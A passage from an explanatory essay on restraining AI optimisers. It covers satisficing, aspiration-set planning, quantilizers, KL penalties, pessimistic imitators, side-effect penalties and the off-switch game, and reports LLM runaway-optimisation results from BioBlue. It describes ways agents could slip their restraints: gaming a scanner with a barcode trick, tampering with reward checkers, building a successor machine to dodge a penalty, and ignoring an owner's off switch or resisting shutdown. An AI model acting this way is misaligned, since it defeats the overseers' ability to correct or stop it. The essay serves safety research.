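| E | 3,000 with probability 0.99, otherwise none | 99% | 2,970 | 1,990 |
| F | 20,000 with probability 0.1, otherwise none | 10% | 2,000 | 2,800 |

An agent that satisfices in Simon's sense examines options one at a time and takes the first acceptable one. If it accepts any expected delivery of at least 1,000 clips, it orders from C without looking at the rest. An agent that maximises its chance of receiving 1,000 clips orders from E. An agent that accepts any plan with an expected delivery of at least 1,000 could order from C, E or F. An agent that tries to keep the delivery as close as possible to 1,000 orders from D, which none of the other three would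 choose.

The agent that orders from E is an expected-utility maximiser. Its utility is 1 for any delivery of at least 1,000 clips and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is its chance of success. It would switch to a fifth supplier that offered a 99.1 per cent chance, whatever else came with the order. It also has the same reason to keep checking as the agent that must make exactly a million clips.

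This agent also gambles when its prospects are poor. If only D and F were available, it would order from F, and nine times in ten the workshop would get nothing instead of 990 clips. Some animals behave similarly. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) cites studies in which animals tended to prefer variable food sources when they expected to get less than they needed, and reliable ones when they expected enough.

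An agent that keeps a quantity near a set point may or may not be a maximiser. A thermostat isn't one, because it only reacts to the current reading. But an agent that compares all its plans and picks the one with the smallest expected distance from 1,000 paperclips is maximising a utility function that peaks at 1,000. It has no reason to acquire a million paperclips, but it might go to great lengths to make deliveries more predictable.

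### Satisficing and the cost of looking further

Philosophers disagree about whether satisficing is a separate way of choosing rationally or just optimising with the cost of the search included. Suppose a woman is selling her house. She gets one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere between £200,000 and £300,000, and each week of waiting costs her £2,000. If she has an offer of r, waiting another week raises the best price by an average of

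(300,000 − r)² / 200,000.

This equals £2,000 when r is £280,000, so a seller who wants as much money as possible should accept the first offer of at least £280,000. To an observer, she looks just like a satisficer who considers £280,000 good enough.

Michael Slote's *Beyond Optimizing* (1989) makes the stronger claim that it can be rational to turn down something better even when it is known, available and free. In one of his examples, someone who isn't hungry would enjoy a snack from a nearby fridge but doesn't take one, because they are fine as they are. Michael Byron replied in *Satisficing and Optimality* (1998) that satisficing is rational only as a means to some wider aim. On his view, if the person had a good reason to skip the snack, such as not wanting to become greedy, then skipping it was the best choice overall.

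The two views give different answers when the seller gets offers of £285,000 and £290,000 on the same day. If she was prepared to stop early only because waiting is expensive, she takes the higher offer. On Slote's view, she could reasonably take the lower one because it is enough. Someone who agrees with Byron would ask what she gains by giving up £5,000. If she wants to help the young family who made the lower offer, then helping them is one of her aims and should count when she compares the offers.

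That reply is persuasive about the seller, but if we count every possible reason as part of what she is optimising, nobody could fail to optimise. Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function raises the same difficulty. Simon also made the separate point that real sellers usually can't calculate the £280,000, because they don't know how likely each offer is.

For AI systems, the source of the level matters more than whether stopping there is rational. If faster communication cut the cost of waiting to £20 a week, the seller who optimises would hold out for £298,000. Cheaper computing would likewise make an agent hold out for more if it settles for less only because searching is expensive, but an agent with £280,000 built into its criterion would still accept that amount. Designers who want an agent to settle for enough therefore need to put the level in its criterion,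 and they can do so without resolving the dispute between Slote and Byron.

### Which acceptable plan the agent carries out

A level determines which plans are acceptable, but not which of them the agent will carry out. The agent that requires an expected delivery of 1,000 clips can order from C, E or F. If it relies on the storeroom scanner, the barcode trick is acceptable too. The agent may also accept taking wire from the workshop next door or, as the researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued, turning itself into a maximiser.

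Something else has to make the final choice, and the agent's safety depends largely on what that is. If the agent takes the first acceptable plan it finds, its choice depends on the order of its search. If it looks at the highest-scoring plans first, as many efficient planners do, it will find the barcode trick before it finds supplier C. Telling the agent to pick the cheapest acceptable plan brings back maximisation, because the agent then looks for the lowest possible cost, which could lead it to steal the wire instead of buying it.

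The agent could instead choose at random among the plans that are good enough. Suppose 5,050 plans would make at least 1,000 clips, and 50 of them are harmful. The agent would then pick a harmful plan about 1 per cent of the time, which is much safer than a maximiser that always picks one. But if it makes a fresh choice every week, the chance of at least one harmful plan in a year is about 40 per cent. Raising the required number of clips also increases the risk. If the owner demands 15,000, perhaps only 50 of the harmless plans still qualify, along with all 50 harmful ones, so half of all random choices would be harmful. An undemanding target therefore makes an agent safer only if the final choice doesn't favour extreme plans.

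### Planning with an aspiration set

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024; slightly corrected in 2025) describes an algorithm that plans towards a range of results. Its user chooses one or more quantities to track, such as clips delivered and money spent, and the range of expected totals that count as acceptable, called the aspiration set. The agent doesn't try to maximise any of these quantities.

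In one example, a shopper has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples, for at most one euro each. If o is the number of oranges, a the number of apples and c the total cost in euros, the aspiration set contains every combination where o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0 and c ≤ o + a = 10. Aspiration sets must be convex, meaning that any average of two acceptable totals is also acceptable.

The agent first works backwards from the end of the task to calculate which expected totals it could still achieve from each state and after each action. With one quantity, these totals form an interval from the lowest to the highest. With several quantities, they form more complicated shapes, so the algorithm uses a simpler shape that fits inside each one. For two quantities this is a triangle, and each corner is the expected total of a policy that the agent has worked out in advance.

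To choose an action, the agent then picks one candidate by any method the designers like, and adds others that would move the expected total in different directions. It gives each candidate its own aspiration. It calculates a probability for each candidate, making the first as likely as possible while keeping the probability-weighted average of their aspirations within the current aspiration. It draws the action at random using these probabilities.

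Suppose the workshop wants ten crates of clips, and the agent has two possible actions, with expected totals of 4 and 12 crates. If it takes the first with probability p, the expected total is 4p + 12(1 − p), which equals 10 when p is 0.25. The agent therefore takes the first action a quarter of the time and the second action the rest. A maximiser would always take the second.

A wider aspiration gives the agent more freedom. If any average from 9 to 11 crates is acceptable, the agent can take the action worth 4 crates up to 37.5 per cent of the time, or the action worth 12 up to 87.5 per cent of the time.

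After acting, the agent adjusts its aspiration to the state it reaches. Suppose its aspiration is 10 crates, and it takes an action that can lead to any expected total from 4 to 16. Half the time 2 crates arrive, and the agent can then add between 0 and 20 more. Otherwise 6 crates arrive, and it can add at most 4 more. Because 10 is halfway between 4 and 16, the agent aims for the middle of whichever range it now faces. It adds 10 crates to the 2, or 2 crates to the 6, for totals of 12 and 8, which average 10. When the aspiration is a range, the agent moves the whole range in the same way and shrinks it if it no longer fits.

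Telling an agent to get at least a certain amount is a special case, in which the aspiration extends up to the highest feasible total. The agent starts as a satisficer, but as its aspiration moves and shrinks, the upper end can fall below the best result still available. According to Dima and colleagues, such an agent avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer.

### What the guarantee covers

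The algorithm guarantees that the expected totals fall within the aspiration set, as long as the set includes something that the policies worked out in advance, or mixtures of them, can achieve. The calculation is also manageable, because preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, and the time per step grows only polynomially with the number of quantities. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove a limit on how long it takes to find suitable starting policies, but in their numerical experiments the number of attempts seemed to grow roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

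The proof assumes a finite environment that never returns to an earlier state. Designers can often arrange this by including the time in the description of each state, though this creates many more states. The agent must also see the full state and know the probability of every transition. If the action it believes is worth 12 crates is really worth 16, the 25/75 mixture has an expected total of 13. Dima and colleagues suggest that agents could learn the necessary policies when an environment is too complex to calculate them, and report that early experiments with a single quantity look promising.

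When there is only one quantity, the agent works out in advance the policies with the lowest and highest expected totals. An agent that aims for 10 crates therefore has a complete plan for getting as many as possible, although it doesn't have to follow it. If the user sets the aspiration very close to the highest feasible total, the agent has to follow something close to that plan.

The guarantee also applies only to the average total. Suppose one action always brings 10 crates, while another brings 0 or 20 with equal probability. Both have an expected total of 10, so both fulfil the aspiration, but the gamble leaves the workshop with nothing half the time. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the variance low. The variance is the expected square of the total minus the square of the expected total, which is 200 − 100 = 100 for the gamble. If the actions worth 4 and 12 always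 bring exactly those totals, the 25/75 mixture has a variance of 112 − 100 = 12.

In the earlier example, the agent could have avoided all variation by adding 8 crates to the first 2, or 4 to the first 6. The basic method of passing the aspiration forward doesn't search for such solutions, so the designers have to specify that the agent should find them.

Designers can also include the probability of an event among the tracked quantities. For example, they could require an expected total of 10 crates and at most a 5 per cent chance of an empty storeroom. The guarantee then covers both requirements and excludes the gamble. But designers have to name each event they want to avoid, so a disaster they didn't think of is as unrestricted as the attributes left out by the designers in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper.

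### Using the remaining freedom for safety

The agent can choose one candidate action freely, so designers can use other criteria for that choice. Dima and colleagues consider even a random choice a useful precaution, since a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. They advise against picking the action that scores best on some safety criterion, because optimising that criterion strongly could also have unintended consequences. Instead, the agent adds up the penalties for each action and chooses it with probability proportional to e^(−β × penalty), where β sets how strongly penalties count. If β is 1 and two actions have penalties of 1 and 3, the agent chooses the first about 88 per cent of the time.

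One proposed penalty is for "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. Disordering potential is the highest entropy, or average uncertainty, that any policy could produce from a given state. If the agent can reach any of n final outcomes directly and reliably, the measure is log₂ n bits.

When the workshop's owner wants to shut the agent down, staying on gives it a choice of nine outcomes (about 3.2 bits), while shutdown leads to only one (0 bits). This penalty would therefore favour accepting shutdown, whereas most of Turner and colleagues' agents have a reason to stay on because it keeps their options open. An agent could also be penalised for departing from a default policy, perhaps one learned from people who do similar work.

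These criteria don't have a guarantee like the one for expected totals. The agent may also need to balance a safe but less useful action with another that brings the average back up, and that second action might be dangerous. The algorithm specifies how the agent chooses, which a level alone does not, but the safety of that choice depends on criteria that designers still have to get right.

### Learning to be satisfied

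The aspiration algorithm needs a model of its environment from the start. Shinriki and colleagues study a much simpler agent that has to learn which options are good. It faces a bandit problem, in which it repeatedly chooses one of several options and each option succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability. Their learning rule, Risk-sensitive Satisficing, gives option i the value

Iᵢ = ρᵢ × (r̄ᵢ − S),

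where ρᵢ is the share of past trials spent on that option, r̄ᵢ is its success rate so far and S is the aspiration level. The agent always picks the option with the highest value.

Suppose the agent has ordered from supplier G 80 times, with 60 per cent of orders arriving, and from supplier H 20 times, with 50 per cent arriving. If S is 0.55, G has a value of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and H has a value of 0.2 × (−0.05) = −0.01, so the agent stays with G. If S is 0.9, neither supplier is good enough. G's value is −0.24 and H's is −0.08, so the agent tries H, which it knows less about. The agent explores when no option meets S, and otherwise stays with one that does.

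If the level is unattainable, the agent never stops exploring. Each order from H raises H's share of the trials and lowers the value the agent assigns to H, until G looks better again. If G's success rate stays at 60 per cent and H's at 50 per cent, the agent ends up placing about 57 per cent of its orders with G and 43 per cent with H, although G is always the better supplier. In simulations, Shinriki and colleagues reduced the losses from unattainable levels by adjusting the level based on experience.

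If the level is halfway between the success rates of the best and second-best options, only the best one is good enough, and satisficing becomes equivalent to optimising. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi had earlier proved that, with this level, the total expected loss compared with always choosing the best option stays finite however long the agent continues. But nobody can set this level exactly without knowing how good the two best options are.

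Shinriki and colleagues also show that the rule works somewhat like Bayesian learning, in which an agent starts with an expectation and revises it as evidence comes in. Adding S to the value above gives an estimate for each option of

qᵢ = (1 − ρᵢ)S + ρᵢr̄ᵢ.

The agent in effect starts by expecting every option to meet its level. When it stops using an option, that option's share of the trials shrinks and its estimate drifts back towards S, even though the agent has discarded no data. If S is 0.55, for example, H's estimate rises from 0.54 to 0.5475 as its share falls from 20 to 5 per cent. Shinriki and colleagues call this "pseudo-forgetting".

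This work shows that a level can guide how an agent learns as well as when it stops. However, an agent in a bandit problem can't change its options, acquire resources or interfere with how success is measured, so the results don't show whether a more capable agent with such a rule would avoid extreme plans. How the level changes also matters, because if it rose every time the agent met it, the agent would slowly maximise.

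### Set points and language models

For many biological goals, having too much is harmful in itself. An animal can overheat as well as freeze, and it keeps its temperature near a set point, a process called homeostasis. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta recommend such goals for AI because they have an optimal zone instead of rewarding ever larger amounts. Reinforcement learning can produce agents that pursue these goals. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes a simulated agent that learned to keep its internal resources close to their set points however long the simulation ran.

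*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can do the same when a prompt explains the goal. It ran four tests on two small models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. At every step, the model saw the current amounts, its reward and the full history of the run, and replied with one or two numbers.

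| Test | What the model had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | Harvest potatoes that regrow faster when more remain | GPT-4o mini harvested too little, and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |
| One set point | Keep one quantity near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two set points | Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both models often drove one quantity far above its target |
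| Diminishing returns | Divide up to 10 units per step between two goals | Both models often put everything into one goal |

The failures with two set points could be extreme. Both targets were 100, and the models could add to a quantity but not reduce it, so the right response to an excess was to wait. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for the first few steps, then began adding too much to the second. From step 31 it mostly increased the amount it added by 5 each time, from 15 to 20 to 25. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the second quantity was 10,984 above its target. The first quantity stayed close to its target.

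In one run of the test with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its units fairly evenly between the two goals. From step 11 it gave all 10 units to the first goal, and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. If the returns had been logarithmic, another unit for the neglected goal would have been worth about seven times as much as one for the favoured goal. Telling the models that balancing the two goals was beneficial improved their performance but didn't eliminate the failures.

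Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models resemble runaway optimisers whose objective drifts towards maximising a single quantity. The prompts told the models to "optimise for the best rewards", which may have encouraged this. But the rewards fell when a quantity moved too far from its target, so the models that kept adding to it were not maximising their reward.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several explanations, including training that adds up rewards without diminishing returns and a tendency to fall back on maximising when uncertain. Another is that the models copied their own recent behaviour. This fits the run in which the additions rose by 5 at a time, since a model trained to continue text may have continued the sequence. Copying would also explain why some models fell into pointless cycles, such as harvesting 2, 3 and 4 potatoes over and over. The tests don't require the history,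 so researchers could remove it and see whether the runaway behaviour disappears. If the behaviour disappears, copying is the likelier explanation.

It is also unclear how often the failures occur. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified them by reading the runs, and published selected extracts but no overall failure rates. Some runs succeeded to the end, but Pihlakas and colleagues say models that started to fail usually didn't recover.

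A related test suggests that more capable models may be better at restraint. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), copies of a single model shared a simulated fishery for up to 12 months. GPT-4o mini again did badly, as did GPT-3.5 and the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models tested. Runs typically failed when the first catch took more than 70 per cent of the fish, and the stock then collapsed within a month or two. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 took less than half at first and kept the fishery going for all 12 months. The test involved one shared resource and far fewer decisions than BioBlue, so it doesn't show whether those models could keep two quantities near their set points for 100 steps.

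## Agents restrained by usual behaviour, side-effect penalties or uncertainty

An agent that chooses at random among acceptable plans is only as safe as the plans it chooses from. In 2015, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), proposed an agent that chooses from actions people ordinarily take. Other researchers have tried to restrain agents by penalising their side effects or by leaving them uncertain about what people want.

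### Choosing among ordinary actions

Taylor's agent is a quantilizer. Its designers choose a fraction q and supply a base distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible action, such as how likely the workshop's clerk would be to place a particular order. The agent ranks the actions by its proxy objective, keeps the highest-scoring ones whose base probabilities add up to q, and draws one of these at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1, it imitates the clerk. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that considers only actions the clerk might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's proposal, describes the agent as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

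Let D(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. An action that makes the cut has Q(a) = D(a)/q, an action at the boundary gets whatever probability is left, and the rest get none. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the action's hidden cost, meaning harm that the proxy objective ignores. If no hidden cost is negative, then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

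The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from relying on the base distribution. If one in a million of the clerk's orders would cause a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause a disaster at most once in ten thousand orders, and would reach that rate only if every disastrous order scored in the top 1 per cent. If a disastrous order had the highest score, as the barcode trick did, a maximiser would choose it every time.

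Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected score. A quantilizer achieves the highest score possible under that limit because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as it can without making any action more than 1/q times as likely as usual.

The designers still have to choose q. Suppose the clerk's orders have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and hidden costs that average at most 1. The top fraction q of orders then has an average score of 100 − 50q and an average hidden cost of up to 1/q.

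| q | Average proxy score | True value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 49 |
| 0.14 | 93 | 86 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.001 | 99.95 | −900 |

A developer who sees only the proxy score has a reason to keep lowering q, just as they might keep raising λ under Goldilocks' Law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that the resulting failure may be sudden, and asks how designers would estimate the expected error.

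### Hidden benefits and a test on games

The proof doesn't allow for hidden benefits, which Carey (2019) considers in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* Suppose 99 per cent of the clerk's orders have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1 per cent have a hidden loss of 99, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the proxy happens to rank the bad orders highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 places only those orders and loses 99 on each one.

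In Carey's extended guarantee, hidden benefits of up to b per action lower the worst case by a further b(1 − q)/q, which is 99 here. If neither benefits nor losses have a limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If losses are limited but benefits aren't, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than quantilizing. Quantilizing therefore suits tasks where the result could be much worse than the proxy indicates but not much better.

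Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a pinball player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the proxy exploited the flaw in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. But only one quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation. It controlled a hopping robot and used the best 1 per cent (q = 0.01) of 3,835 recorded attempts. In pinball, the only task covered by the guarantee, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The top 1 per cent of the 380 recorded games was only about four games, and this shortage of examples may partly explain the result.

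### Many small choices

The bound weakens quickly if an agent quantilizes each step separately. Suppose the clerk places an unusually large order for wire about one week in ten. Six such orders in a row would corner the local market, but if her weekly choices are independent, the chance of this in any given six weeks is one in a million. An agent with q = 0.1 whose proxy gives higher scores to larger stocks will place the large order every week, because those orders make up the top tenth. It is therefore certain to corner the market in six weeks, even though each order is fairly ordinary.

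Over n separate choices, a quantilizer can make a sequence of actions at most (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as it would otherwise be. Here that limit is a million, which is enough to turn a one in a million chance into a certainty. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

The agent could instead draw a plan for the whole year from the best 1 per cent of yearly plans. The limit is then a factor of 100 for the year, however many orders the plan contains, but the agent has less room to improve on the clerk. If it spreads its advantage evenly over 52 weeks, it can make each week's order only about 9 per cent more likely than the clerk would, since 100^(1/52) is about 1.09.

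### A base that is both safe and useful

Another objection is that a quantilizer resembles a perfect optimiser whose output is limited to about log₂(1/q) bits. If plans are drawn at random from the base distribution and numbered, about one in 100 will be in the top 1 per cent, so an optimiser that can name any of the first few hundred will almost certainly find one. Naming it takes eight or nine bits, compared with log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. Critics conclude that quantilizing adds little to the older idea of restricting an AI's output, which many safety researchers already consider inadequate. A few bits might be enough to specify a short program that does something drastic.

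How dangerous those bits are depends on the base distribution they select from. With q = 0.25, the optimiser has two bits and picks one of four plans that the clerk might have made herself, so it can't do much harm, however intelligent it is. It can select a drastic program only if the base distribution makes that program reasonably likely, as a distribution over random programs would. The objection is therefore serious for that kind of distribution but much weaker for an accurate model of a careful person.

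The choice of base also affects whether a quantilizer seeks power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses quantilizers with a uniform base, which gives every option the same probability. With this base over the ten outcomes in the shutdown example, and rewards drawn at random, a quantilizer accepts shutdown one time in ten whatever q is, just like a maximiser. But if the base is the behaviour of a clerk who would accept shutdown 999 times in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 resists at most 1 per cent of the time.

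However, a safe base may not contain the plans people need. If the clerk would find a cure for cancer once in a trillion attempts, q must be around one in a trillion before the agent is likely to propose one. At that setting, a disaster the clerk would cause once in a million attempts could become certain. Quantilizing can more reliably produce work as good as people's own best, but it offers little protection when useful plans are rarer than dangerous ones.

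Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) suggests using a generative model as the base. The designers ask the model to describe how a good person would do a task, draw several answers and keep the one that scores highest. With 100 draws, a disastrous answer is at most 100 times more likely than with one draw. But the model may imitate someone who merely believes they are good. Carey points out that language models can be treated as quantilizers, with q equal to the chance that a person would write the prompt. For most detailed prompts that chance is tiny, so the guarantee is very weak.

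### Penalties for departing from a reference model

The penalty that developers use to keep a language model near its starting point is a related restraint. If π₀ is the reference model they start from and π is the model in training, they choose π to maximise

E[U(π)] − β × D(π ‖ π₀),

where U is a proxy reward learned from human ratings and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)). This is the constrained agent in Goldilocks' Law, with β in place of 1/λ.

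A quantilizer limits how much likelier any single output can become, whereas D is an average over outputs. Suppose a model gives a disastrous output with probability one in a million, and training raises this to one in a hundred without otherwise changing the model's behaviour. D is then only about 0.08 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a D of 4.6 nats, yet it gives the disastrous output with probability at most one in ten thousand.

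*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when this weakness matters. It splits the proxy reward into true utility and an error, and examines how often the error is very large. A distribution is light-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks at least as fast as some exponential as t grows, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose a model behaves like its reference model except that, with probability 1/t, it produces an output with a proxy reward above t. This raises its average proxy reward by at least about 1. The table shows its divergence from the reference model, in nats, when the reference model's proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

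| Reward level t | Divergence with a heavy tail | Divergence with a light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

If the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the model can make its errors rarer and larger until the penalty almost disappears, and still get the same extra reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the reference model, while being no more useful than it. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty enough makes the model arbitrarily useful.

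Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models overrated. The best string was so improbable that a model using it 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by only a few hundredths. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. But errors in real reward models are probably not independent of usefulness. Kwa and colleagues suggest this is why an earlier study by Leo Gao and colleagues found that true performance fell under heavy optimisation.

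### Imitators that can't rule things out

The reference model can be a problem even if the reward has no extreme errors. A designer wants the agent to stay close to a trusted person's behaviour, but usually has only a model trained to imitate that person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can be close to the imitator and still very far from the person. If the clerk would never forge an invoice but her imitator gives forgery a small probability, an agent that matches the imitator has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from her.

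Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives simpler ones more weight. One hypothesis might be that the clerk always orders carefully. Another might be that she orders carefully until a supplier first goes bankrupt, and from then on does whatever maximises the scanner count. If no supplier has gone bankrupt yet, her records fit both equally well. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe than the first, it has about a millionth of the weight.

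An agent can exploit that one-in-a-million probability by waiting for the first bankruptcy and then maximising. This adds at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, to its total divergence. Each order doesn't add another 20 bits, because once the agent has started maximising, the imitator assigns an increasing probability to it continuing. More records of the clerk's behaviour hardly help. They rule out some events as triggers, but the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows extremely slowly.

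Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model, Mixtral, which played a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies were. Each agent had a fixed divergence budget for the whole conversation. Agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, when the agent switched to silence. Agents with 10 nats did this less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat agents in 89 per cent of comparisons and to the 10-nat agents in 85 per cent.

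The teacher in the experiment only fell silent, which is far from a catastrophe, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the model was too weak to test the theorem directly. The experiment does support one step in the argument, that an agent allowed only a small divergence from human behaviour can still switch to a simple behaviour that people rarely show. It also suggests that developers should limit the divergence over a whole conversation instead of per word, since staying silent adds little divergence once the silence has begun.

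The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, three hypotheses about the clerk might give these probabilities.

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order from A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
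| Order from B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Take the neighbour's wire | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The remaining 0.25 is the probability of asking a person for help. If the set includes the true hypothesis, the imitator is never more likely than the clerk to take a given action. An agent within a given divergence of the imitator is then within the same divergence of the clerk. Requests for help also become rare over time. But nobody yet knew how to compute a good approximation of such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

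Many developers have since moved away from the setting these papers studied. They train models to reason by rewarding answers that a program can check, and some leave out the penalty. ByteDance researchers dropped it from DAPO, a method published in 2025, because they expected a model learning to reason at length to move far from its starting point. A reward of 0 or 1 has no heavy tail, so the argument in *Catastrophic Goodhart* doesn't apply in its original form. But an agent can still get a 1 by tampering with the checker, and without the penalty nothing in the objective keeps it near the reference model.

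### Penalising side effects

A designer who can't list everything an agent should leave alone might penalise large changes in general. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a penalty of this kind in 2020, called attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random, and penalise it for changing how well it could achieve them. The adjusted reward for taking action a in state s is

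R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the ordinary reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal.

Suppose the workshop agent has two auxiliary goals, on which it could score 40 and 60 after doing nothing. Filling an ordinary order earns a reward of 1 and changes these scores to 39 and 62. The sizes of the changes add up to 3, which is divided by the original total of 100, so the penalty is λ × 3/100. Seizing the warehouse next door earns 1.5 but raises the scores to 90 and 110, so the penalty is λ × 100/100. With λ = 1, the net reward is 0.97 for filling the order and 0.5 for seizing the warehouse, so filling the order is better. With λ = 0.1, the net rewards are 0.997 and 1.4, so seizing the warehouse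 is better.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses because resources help with most goals. An agent that disables its off switch can also then achieve more than if it had done nothing, so the formula penalises it even if nobody thought to forbid this. Turner and his co-authors found that, in small simulated worlds, agents with random auxiliary goals could finish their tasks without disabling an off switch or causing the irreversible damage that ordinary agents caused.

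The effect of a side-effect penalty depends on what the designers compare the present world with. If they compare it with the world at the start, the agent is penalised when customers take clips from the shelf, so it has a reason to stop them. They could instead compare it with the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. Suppose the agent earns a reward by bringing a delivery of clips in from the rain. Without the agent, the rain would have ruined the clips, so after earning the reward it can reduce its penalty by putting them back outside.

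The formula above avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the delivery is indoors, leaving it there incurs no penalty. But this comparison can miss delayed harm. If the agent leaves a heater on beside some cardboard, it could still switch the heater off before pursuing any of its auxiliary goals, so the totals barely change. An hour later, doing nothing means leaving the heater on, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting the fire start. The method also depends on doing nothing being safe, which it isn't for an agent driving a lorry.

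Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that an agent can also avoid most of the penalty without being restrained. It might build a second machine that pursues the main goal with no penalty of its own. The machine seizes the warehouse but locks the original agent out, so the agent could still get only 40 and 60 for its auxiliary goals. The formula measures the agent's own abilities, so it registers almost no change. Building the machine may incur a penalty, but only once.

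Designers could also try to measure the abilities of the second machine, or of the people it affects. They would then have to specify which machines count as the agent's and which people's abilities matter, and a general penalty was appealing because it was meant to avoid such lists. The penalty seems useful for agents that can't find these workarounds, such as those in the simulations, but it is a weak safeguard against agents that plan well enough to build successors.

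### Uncertainty about what people want

Quantilizers and side-effect penalties restrict how an agent pursues its objective. The computer scientist Stuart Russell instead proposes an agent that tries to satisfy people's preferences but is unsure what they are, so it has a reason to let people correct it. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

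Suppose the workshop agent is considering an order worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the agent places the order, it expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. It can also propose the order and leave the off switch within reach of the owner, who knows what the order is worth to her. She will allow the order if it is good for her and switch the agent off if it is bad, so the agent expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

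In general, if U is the unknown value of the action, deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than E[U] or 0. This is Good's result about free information, with the owner's decision in place of the test. The agent still maximises expected utility, but it would lose information it needs by disabling the off switch.

The incentive to defer shrinks as the agent becomes more certain that the order is good. If p is the probability that the order is good, acting is worth 30p − 20 and deferring to a perfectly informed owner is worth 10p, so deferring is worth 20(1 − p) more. The incentive can also reverse if the agent thinks the owner makes mistakes, as the last column shows.

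| Probability that the order is good | Act | Defer to an owner who never errs | Defer to an owner who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 8.45 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.40 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

At 99 per cent certainty, the agent does better by ignoring an owner who errs more than about 2 per cent of the time. A small delay can also lead the agent to ignore its owner. If waiting for an answer lowers its payoff by 0.3, the agent will still defer at 90 per cent certainty but not at 99 per cent.

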